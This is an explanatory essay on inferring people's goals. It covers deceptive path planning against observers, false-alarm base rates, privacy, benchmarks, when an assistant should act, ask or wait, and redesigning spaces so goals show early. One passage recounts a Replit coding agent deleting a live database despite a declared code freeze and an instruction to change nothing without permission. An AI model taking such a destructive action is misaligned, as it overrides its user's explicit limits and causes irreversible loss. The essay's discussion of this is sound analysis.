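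Every magic trick has a method, which is what the magician does, and an effect, which is what the audience comes to believe. Misdirection draws people away from the method and towards the effect. Some misdirection works on attention. People relax when a trick seems to be over or when they have seen the same movement several times, so the magician acts then. Some works on reasoning, by giving an action an innocent purpose. For example, a magician can take a pen out of a pocket as an excuse for putting a coin in. Misdirection can also work on memory. A magician may "remind" a spectator that they chose a card freely from a shuffled pack, when in fact they chose it before the pack was shuffled.

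A magician can use the same routine on one audience after another without knowing anything about the people watching. Masters and colleagues conclude that the audience's errors are predictable enough to model mathematically. The errors are systematic biases in the observer, and the actor exploits them.

A machine's errors can be as predictable as a person's, even though a machine does not relax when a trick seems to be over. Masters and Sardina's self-modulating beta, for instance, does not recover after an actor wastes effort, so the actor can walk one loop at the start and keep the recogniser's confidence lower for the rest of the journey. A recogniser is therefore easier to fool when people can read its formula or experiment with it.

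### Looking for steps that someone has hidden

An observer can respond to concealment by assuming it has not seen everything. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) applies this idea to intruders in a computer network. Its plan library breaks data theft into five steps: scanning the system, breaking in, gaining full control, stealing the data and cleaning up the traces. Vandalism starts with the same scan and break-in but continues with altering a web page.

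Suppose the observer sees only a break-in and, later, that someone has deleted the system's logs. The observer infers a scan, because the library requires one before any break-in, and a cleanup, because the logs are gone. An intruder can hide the act of cleaning up much more easily than its result. If the observer allows for up to three unseen actions, nine sequences fit the evidence, and theft and vandalism are equally likely.

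With a limit of two unseen actions, an observer that has seen only a break-in would conclude that the intruder has not stolen anything yet, because stealing is the fourth step and at most three have happened. Geib and Goldman suggest replacing the limit with a probability for each number of unseen actions. They assume that every report is true, so an intruder who planted a false log entry would mislead the observer.

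Every goal in the example's library is hostile, which is a more serious problem for ordinary use. The recogniser would label an administrator who deletes old logs as a thief or a vandal. It should treat hostile intent as one hypothesis among several, including routine maintenance, and assign each a prior probability. In many settings the prior for hostility is very low. *Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world* describes the usual problem in intelligence work as finding a few covert agents in a large, otherwise harmless population.

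### Treating recognition as a game

Plan recognition methods that fill in unobserved steps treat them as missing by accident. Lisý, Píbil and colleagues (2012) object in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* that a hostile actor chooses actions because they are hard to see. They model recognition as a game in which the observer chooses where to look and the actor chooses what to do. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side can do better by changing only its own.

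Lisý and colleagues' introductory example has three plans, A, B and C, with expected values to the actor of 9, 9 and 7. Based on the observations alone, the plans' probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary recogniser picks C, as does one that multiplies each probability by the plan's value, since the products are 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5. Lisý and colleagues pick B, because a rational actor would never choose a plan worth 7 when others are worth 9, and the observations favour B over A.

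Rationality here means strict optimality, so the observer has the same weakness as the 2009 test and fails to recognize an intruder who picks C by mistake. The values must also account for detection. In the full game, the actor's payoff is the plan's value divided by one plus the number of actions that the observer identifies correctly. A plan with a value of 9 yields only 4.5 after one correct identification, so an unnoticed plan with a value of 7 would be the better choice.

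The calculation is also very large. With five choices for each side and ten moves, the full game tree has more than 10²⁰ positions. Lisý and colleagues shrink the tree by using the fact that neither side sees the other's choices directly, but they still have to approximate the solution by random sampling.

In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) found an equilibrium that is much easier to compute. Their observer guards two places and, after each step the actor takes, permanently assigns a unit of protection to one of them. In the grid example, with A as the more likely target beforehand, the observer protects A if the step brought the actor closer to A than ever before, and otherwise protects B.

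An actor heading for A must end up ten squares closer to it, so A receives ten units by any route that avoids B. A would have received the same amount if the observer had known the goal from the start, so detours don't help the actor. An actor heading for B can do better, because the four steps that B's route shares with A's draw four units to A, leaving B with four instead of eight. An observer who expects deception therefore protects the likely target fully, but someone who wants the unlikely one can still benefit from appearing to head for the likely one.

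In equilibrium, the actor chooses at random between shortest and longer routes, so the observer can't learn too much from any one route. The method requires exactly two possible goals and prior probabilities that both sides know. It also assumes that whatever the actor gains, the observer loses. That may be true of a guard and an attacker, but a cook loses nothing when a robot correctly guesses that the cook is making a birthday cake.

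### Learning across repeated encounters

An actor who repeatedly deceives the same observer risks forming a habit that the observer can learn. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 encounters on grids with five possible goals. In each encounter, a neural network saw roughly the first half of the actor's path and predicted the goal. It then received the rest of the path and the correct goal, and updated itself.

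A standard method that keeps to ambiguous paths deceived the network well at first, because the network had trained only on honest paths. But the method's paths hardly varied, so the network learned which goal they led to. Changing the path in response to each prediction did not help for long, because the network had always learned more by the time the actor adapted. Cao and colleagues' method anticipates how the network will learn. It kept the probability that the network gave the real goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. In a further test, simulated pirates chased the actor towards whichever goal the network rated most likely. They caught every kind of actor more often as the encounters went on, but they caught the one using Cao and colleagues' method least often.

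Learning therefore helps the observer even against a very capable deceiver, but this observer was shown the true goal after every encounter, and real observers seldom get that information. A bank may eventually find out which customers committed fraud, but a shop never learns what most people who left without buying anything had wanted. The actor also had an unusual advantage because it could see the network's predictions.

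### Honest people who look like deceivers

An observer that allows for deception will also suspect people who are lost, forgetful or just unusual. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, by Masters and colleagues, measured how people judge such cases. Thirty participants watched videos of simulated robots and vehicles in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network. They knew that some of the robots and vehicles might have harmful goals. They could press one button to mark the behaviour as suspicious and then another to stop it.

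| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Steps before marking | Steps from marking to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a harmless goal | 23% | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 2.5 |
| Loitering near a dangerous goal | 87% | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Keeping two goals equally likely | 85% | 23.9 | 2.6 |
| Repeated detours to hide the goal | 88% | 30.2 | 4.4 |

Participants marked almost a quarter of the harmless runs as suspicious, even though these runs were perfectly efficient. They took longest to notice the most deliberate deception, repeated detours. Loitering, which involved random movements, kept them in doubt longest, so aimless movement evidently attracts more lasting suspicion than skilled concealment.

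The study probably understates the problem for odd but honest people. Every robot that loitered was heading for a dangerous goal, so the results don't show how often participants would have suspected a robot that loitered harmlessly. On the other hand, four in five clips ended at a dangerous goal, which may have made participants more likely to suspect the robots in the rest.

Outside the laboratory, deceivers are usually rare, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose that 1 person in 100 is concealing a harmful goal, and that a detector flags 90% of these people and 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people:

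- 100 are deceivers, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not, and the detector flags 990 of them.

Of the 1,080 people flagged, 90 are deceivers, or about 8%. At the rates in the video study, 88% and 23%, the share of deceivers would be under 4%. If only 1 person in 1,000 were a deceiver, fewer than 1% of the people flagged by even the better detector would be deceivers.

When deceivers are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more deceivers. Suppose 1 person in 100 is a deceiver, and a detector flags 90% of deceivers and 10% of everyone else. About 8% of the people it flags would be deceivers. Catching every deceiver would raise that share to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%. A second check with the original error rates would raise it to 45% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. They often would not be, since both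 cameras could flag someone who walks oddly because of a bad hip.

For the same reason, false alarms fall on some people far more than others. Suppose 5% of honest people have a habit that looks suspicious, and the detector flags 80% of them but only 6.3% of the rest. The overall rate is still 10%, but this small group receives 40% of the false alarms and will keep receiving them, which a builder who knows only the overall rate would miss.

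### Whether every goal should be open to inference

The person being watched may have good reason to conceal a goal, though the discussion so far has treated concealment as an obstacle. Masters and Sardina observe that researchers who favour deceptive planning sometimes call it "privacy protection". Their example is a convoy that takes an important person to one of five destinations while an assassin's controller tries to work out which. Cao and colleagues mention vans carrying cash. In both cases the observer is a criminal, and most people would want the actor to mislead the observer.

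The argument also applies to people with less to fear. A recogniser that works well on everyone can reveal a pregnancy, a job search or a visit to a lawyer to whoever owns the cameras, even if the person only walked down a street. Treating evasive behaviour as a sign of guilt makes this worse, because anyone who tries to keep such a goal private then looks like a suspect. On this view, some goals should stay hidden, and a recogniser's failure to find them is not a defect.

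The security argument against a right to conceal one's purpose is that the harm may be irreversible by the time the goal is obvious. Masters and colleagues give this as their reason for studying suspicious behaviour in places such as airports and hospitals. The right also protects the few people who intend to hurt others, and an observer can't deny it to them without first knowing who they are.

The reply is strong for an airport gate but very weak for a kitchen, where the robot works for the cook and a secret plan to bake a cake endangers nobody. Even at the airport, guards can do their job without knowing where everyone is going. Masters and Sardina suggest calculating the radius for the one place that needs protection and paying attention only to people who come within it. With five possible destinations, calculating the radius takes nine runs of a route planner.

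How much warning the guards get depends on the building's layout. If the exit lies directly beyond the protected door, b equals a + c and the radius is zero, so an intruder looks like anyone leaving the building until the intruder stops at the door. The guards would then have to watch people more widely, or the owners could move the exit.

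## Testing the observer on people and deciding when it may act

A wrong guess about where a traveller is heading does no harm until a guard stops someone because of it. Before anyone acts on a recogniser's guesses, its builder needs to know how often they are right for the people it will watch and how much a wrong guess would harm those people. Published accuracy figures seldom show how often the guesses will be right, because most were measured on computer-generated behaviour.

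### Benchmarks written by planners

Most researchers test their recognisers on the problems that Ramírez and Geffner published, or on sets derived from them. In these problems, a planner produced a plan for a known goal and the researchers hid some of its actions. A recogniser built on a planner has an advantage here because it uses the same actions and costs as the program that generated the behaviour, and that program never forgets where things are. Even Elhadad and colleagues, who built GRAIL to cope with human bias, tested it on trajectories that they produced by hand or that came from trained software.

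A planner's search method can also make it favour one of several equally good plans. For example, it may always fetch the pot before the onion, even when the reverse order would be just as good. A recogniser can score well by matching that order, and the benchmark won't reveal this if it contains only one plan for the goal.

*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (February 2026) addresses this with a top-k planner, which returns several different plans for one goal. In the paper's example, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell "draw", and the other candidate words are "raw", "row" and "ear". The researchers generated five plans for "draw" and hid half the actions in each. A recogniser that uses landmarks, which are steps required to reach a goal, identified the word from only one of the five plans.

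They then made five versions of every problem in the 2009 set and scored the recogniser by the share of versions it solved. The table shows its precision, the share of the goals it named that were correct, by the number of versions it had to solve for a problem to count.

| Actions seen | At least one of five | At least three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
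| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The paper treats the decline from left to right as a sign of planner bias, but some decline would occur without any bias. A recogniser that solved 80% of versions, with independent errors, would solve all five only 33% of the time. The "draw" example is stronger evidence of bias because the answer depended on which plan the actor followed. The new problems still come from a planner, so they test whether a recogniser can handle several sensible ways of reaching a goal but don't include inefficient behaviour, such as a cook opening the fridge twice.

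### What tests on people have measured

In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared how well a rational model and a learned one predicted real people's moves. They paid 200 online workers to play 15 games each, walking to an assigned goal on a 6-by-6 grid with some squares blocked. A neural network trained on 160 of the workers predicted 84% of the moves of 20 others. A model that always takes a shortest path predicted 71%.

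Not all of the missing 29% is irrationality. The shortest-path model probably had to name a single move, in which case it would often have been wrong about perfectly efficient people who took a different route of the same length. A Boltzmann model with a fitted beta would have been a fairer comparison, because it divides probability between equally good moves.

The network predicted 92% of the moves of workers it had trained on, eight percentage points more than for new people. Splitting each worker's moves between the training and test data would probably have hidden much of that gap.

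In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) had 100 people act as both actor and observer in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a marked square and can get stuck because they can't pull it back. The participants first tried 23 puzzles, nine of them impossible, and could press a button to give up. They then watched the opening moves of other games and judged which of two squares the player was aiming for.

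When people played the puzzles themselves, they took about 15 steps on average before declaring one impossible, so most of them evidently started moving before they had planned to the end. When they observed another player, they relied mainly on the moves to infer the goal. Their average confidence in a solvable goal fell from 0.56 to 0.24 when the player moved towards an unsolvable one. A recogniser that considers only achievable goals could not have made the same judgement.

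Pauses affected people's judgments when the moves revealed little about the player's goal. A quick move raised people's confidence that the player wanted the easier of two goals from 0.69 to 0.86, while a slow one raised it only to 0.75. *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, had argued for using this evidence. In the 2024 comparison, though, models that included pauses matched people's judgments no better overall than models that used only moves.

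The models that matched people best assumed a player who plans a little, acts and plans again. Those that used Ramírez and Geffner's approach matched worst, but they were at a disadvantage because the researchers had designed two of the three kinds of puzzle so that a model assuming optimal planning could learn nothing from the moves. The comparison also measured agreement with onlookers, which does not prove accuracy. The first half of the experiment is more useful to someone building a recogniser, because it recorded people pursuing goals that the researchers had assigned. Those recordings could be used to measure how often a recogniser picks the right square.

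### Setting up a test

To test a kitchen robot, a builder can assign dishes to some cooks and let others choose their own. Those who choose must write the dish on a card and seal it before they start, so that the builder has a record of the goal even though the choice was natural. A few of the assigned dishes should be missing from the robot's list, to check that its alarm for unlisted goals works.

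Each person's recordings should all go in either the training data or the test data, so that the test measures how well the robot does with a stranger. If the robot will keep learning from its owner, it also needs a test on newer recordings of the owner.

The builder can then test three recognisers on the same observations. One uses only how often people make each dish, one is a Boltzmann model with beta fitted to the training group, and one learns from the training group's behaviour. Comparing the other two with the first shows how much the robot gains by watching. Because the robot will act on the probabilities, −ln(q) is a better score than how often the top-ranked dish is correct, where q is the probability given to the true dish and lower scores are better. A recogniser that gives the true dish a probability of 0.4 scores 0.9, and one that gives it 0.02 scores 3.9, so confident errors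 count heavily.

Calibration needs checking group by group. Suppose the robot gives its leading dish a probability of 0.95 on 1,000 occasions and is right on 950 of them. The probability matches the overall success rate, but the total could consist of 788 correct guesses out of 800 for experienced cooks, 90 out of 100 for novices and 72 out of 100 for people with a memory impairment. The robot would then be overconfident with novices and people with a memory impairment, who most need help.

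Getting 72 of 100 guesses right is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 81%. This rules out 95%, but the range is wide because a hundred guesses is a small sample. If the guesses come from only five people, the uncertainty is even larger, because each person tends to repeat the same mistakes.

An observer can be poorly calibrated for a group whose members are as rational as anyone else. A cook in a wheelchair may always take the route that requires the least effort, yet seem inefficient to a robot that measures effort by a walker's steps. The builder should then correct how the robot measures effort, because lowering beta would discard good evidence.

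### Act, ask or wait

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies decision theory to when software should help without being asked. The software should act only if, given its uncertainty about the user's goal, acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing.

Suppose that correct help is worth 3 to the cook, wrong help costs 9 and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the robot has the right dish, acting is worth

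3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9,

which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. The robot can also ask. If a question costs the cook 1 in attention and always gets a true answer, the robot then helps correctly, so asking is worth 3 − 1 = 2 whatever p is. Acting beats asking only if 12p − 9 is more than 2, which requires p to be above 11/12, or about 0.92.

| Probability of the leading dish | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
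|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 2 | 0 |

Doing nothing is never the best choice here, because the robot can ask an open question and help with any dish the cook names. Suppose instead that it can only ask "Are you making soup?" and can't help if the cook says no. Asking is then worth 3p − 1, where p is the probability that the cook is making soup. The robot should wait when p is below 1/3, ask when p is between 1/3 and 8/9, and act when p is higher. Mutlu, in a 2026 university lecture on Horvitz's analysis, calls the three options act, ask and wait.

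The thresholds depend on the kind of help. The loss to the cook from setting out soup bowls by mistake might be 1 instead of 9, and the robot could then set them out at any probability above 0.25. Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the system is unsure. His scheduling assistant, LookOut, read email and tried to fill in appointments. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

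Questions don't all cost the same either. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives AI agents a budget of interruptions and charges each session

U = R − λA,

where R is the reward from the task, A is the attention the agent has used up and λ is the reward the user would give up to save one unit of attention. A question adds more to A if it demands more effort or is less valuable. In the kitchen, asking a cook who is carrying a pan of boiling water might cost 2.5. Asking would then be worth only 0.5, and acting would beat it above about 0.79. Often the robot should simply wait until the cook has put the pan down, by which time it may have seen enough to make the question unnecessary.

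An observer can know a person's goal without knowing whether they want help. *PRISM* (2026) describes an assistant that estimates both whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it. It speaks only if the chance of acceptance exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how harmful false alarms and misses are, and it rises when the need seems small. If the robot is 95% sure that the person is making soup, but only 80% of people making soup want someone else to lay out the bowls, then p in the formula should be 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Acting is then worth 0.12, so the robot should ask.

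### When the probability or the answer is wrong

These thresholds depend on well-calibrated probabilities. At a stated probability of 0.95, the robot acts and its expected gain is 2.4 each time, but the actual results differ greatly between the groups in the calibration example.

| Group | How often the robot is right | Acting | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced cooks | 98.5% | 2.82 | 2 |
| Novices | 90% | 1.80 | 2 |
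| People with a memory impairment | 72% | −0.36 | 2 |

Acting does produce an average gain of 2.4 across everyone, so the robot would pass an overall test. But people with a memory impairment would be better off if it did nothing. If the robot acted for the experienced cooks and asked everyone else, the average gain would rise to about 2.66.

The figure of 2 for asking assumes a straight answer. Suppose that half the time the cook gives a vague reply such as "oh, this and that", whatever the dish. The robot then still incurs the 2 for asking and must decide using p as it stood before the question. Acting now is therefore better than asking when p is above 0.83, instead of 0.92, because a question that may get no useful answer is worth less.

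An evasive answer is usually evidence too, though. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.85 to soup and 0.15 to a secret birthday cake, and that one in ten soup-makers would dodge the question, compared with eight in ten secret bakers. After a dodge, the probability of soup falls to about 0.41. Acting on the soup hypothesis now has an expected value of about −4, so the robot should leave the cook alone. It should probably do that even without the calculation, because people who avoid a question about their plans seldom want to be asked again.

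False answers do more damage if the robot always believes them. Asking is worth 0.8 when one answer in ten is false, and nothing when one in six is false. The secret baker is an exception, because a cook who says "soup" to protect the surprise may want the robot to lay out soup bowls.

### Two assistants that got it wrong

The best-known software that guesses its users' goals is the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that Microsoft released with Office 97. It grew out of a research project that began in 1993, which Horvitz describes in *Lumiere Project*. The project used Bayesian models to relate a user's goals and needs to their recent actions, the state of the program and the words in their questions. A prototype for Excel also estimated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment, and opened a small window only if that probability passed a threshold the user could set.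 If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed.

The released Assistant kept only part of this. It had no lasting record of a user's skills, considered only the latest few actions and used Bayesian inference only when someone asked for help. Simpler rules produced the unrequested tips, including the notorious offer of help to anyone who seemed to be writing a letter. The guess was often right, but people who had written hundreds of letters didn't need the help. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. This history is a better argument for setting a threshold for offering help than for giving up on inferring goals, although nobody knows whether the full prototype would have annoyed millions of users less.

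The stakes were far higher in July 2025, when a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database while the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without permission, so he had openly stated what he wanted. The agent had apparently treated some empty query results as a fault to repair.

If a correct repair scores 3 and a wrong deletion scores -1,000, acting is better than doing nothing only when the probability of being correct is above 0.997. A builder would need thousands of test cases to show that a stated probability of 0.997 can be trusted, so it is safer to make such actions impossible without explicit permission. Replit's response was along these lines: it separated test databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

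### Letting the user see and correct the guess

LookOut put its guesses into an ordinary appointment form, which the user could edit before saving. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar. A kitchen robot could similarly show "soup?" on a small screen and let the cook tap another dish.

Showing people the agent's guess about their goal may not be enough to improve the team's performance. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), people played a game with an agent that fetched things for them. The agent lowered the probability of any workstation the player moved away from, and set off once one station's probability passed a threshold. Some players could always see which goals the agent still considered possible, some could see them by pressing a button and some never could. Seeing these goals improved players' sense of collaboration but not the team's performance.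 The experiment varied what players could see, but a person who sees a wrong guess also needs a quick way to correct it.

The robot should treat the cook's correction as final for the current task. If it treats the correction only as more evidence, it can explain the objection away as a slip or an impulse, which is the danger Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Corrections also give the builder labelled examples, but the absence of a correction does not mean that the robot was right. If the robot helps 100 times and gets 20 wrong, but the cook corrects only 10 of those errors, its accuracy will appear to be 90% when it is really 80%. Asking the cook about a small random sample of occasions would give a fairer estimate. The screen should face the cook, because the robot's guess may reveal a goal that the cook wants to keep secret from other people.

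### Changing the setting so that goals show earlier

A builder can change the surroundings instead of the observer, so that people's first steps reveal more about their goals. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced this approach, called goal recognition design, in 2014. Their measure, worst case distinctiveness, is the greatest number of steps an actor can take while at least two goals remain possible.

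In a kitchen, soup and boiled potatoes might both begin with fetching the pot, filling it and putting it on the stove, so the first three steps are ambiguous. If the soup pot and the potato pot are in different cupboards, the first step shows which dish the cook is making, and the measure falls to zero. This works only if the cook takes the right pot. If the cook takes the soup pot out of habit, whatever the dish, the three steps are ambiguous again.

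Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, therefore gave the actor a budget for detours. A plan for goal g is permitted if

cost of the plan ≤ c(g) + b,

where c(g) is the cost of the cheapest plan and b is the budget. A sequence of steps is ambiguous if permitted plans for two different goals both begin with it. Raising b permits more plans, so it can lengthen the period of ambiguity but never shorten it.

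*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) gives the clearest example. Passengers enter an airport hall and head for either the domestic or the international gates. If they take shortest routes, they can walk four steps before they have to turn and reveal their destination. A single barrier just inside the entrance cuts this to zero without making either journey longer. If passengers may stray by up to two steps, however, their destination can remain ambiguous for six. A designer who assumed perfect efficiency would put up the single barrier, which makes no difference in this case. Cutting the six steps to zero takes three barriers.

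Such improvements are not always available. In the 2015 experiments, Keren and colleagues allowed detours of up to four steps and let a program remove up to four actions from each problem. The program shortened the longest ambiguous path in 42% of the navigation problems, by an average of 1.7 steps, and in 35% of the block-stacking problems, by an average of 1.3 steps. It often reached its one-hour limit before trying every combination, so better designs may exist.

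A budget for detours sets how far people are assumed to stray, but not in which direction. The same is true of the limit of at most m suboptimal actions in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022). Both protect against any behaviour within the limit, including detours that nobody takes, but not against a habit that exceeds it.

Kasumba and colleagues replaced the limit with the neural network they had trained on people's moves. They trained a second network to predict how long goals would stay ambiguous in a layout, and the program used it to decide which squares to block or open. They then recruited another 200 workers and gave each 30 grids, either in their original form or after one of three kinds of redesign. People with different goals shared the fewest opening moves in the grids the program had designed around human behaviour.

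People's goals were also easier to infer in those grids, but that result is slightly circular, because the recogniser took its likelihoods from the same model of behaviour that had guided the design. The count of shared moves doesn't have this problem. A separate limitation is that the program could make up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, far more than an airport or a family would accept.

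The same tools could also help hide people's goals. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines a measure of how long goals stay impossible to tell apart, as well as one of how soon they become clear. A clinic that shares an entrance with a gym and a café gives its patients some privacy, because someone watching the entrance can't tell which of the three a visitor is going to. A barrier that sorted visitors at the door would remove that privacy.

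Rearranging a home can also change the behaviour that the observer has learned to interpret. Keren and colleagues suggest moving the furniture in the home of someone with a disability so that the system can detect early when they approach a hot oven. But a person whose memory is failing may find the kettle only because it has stood in the same place for twenty years. After the move they may search and hesitate more, and the old recordings would no longer match their behaviour. The builder has to repeat the test with that person in the new layout before letting the system act.
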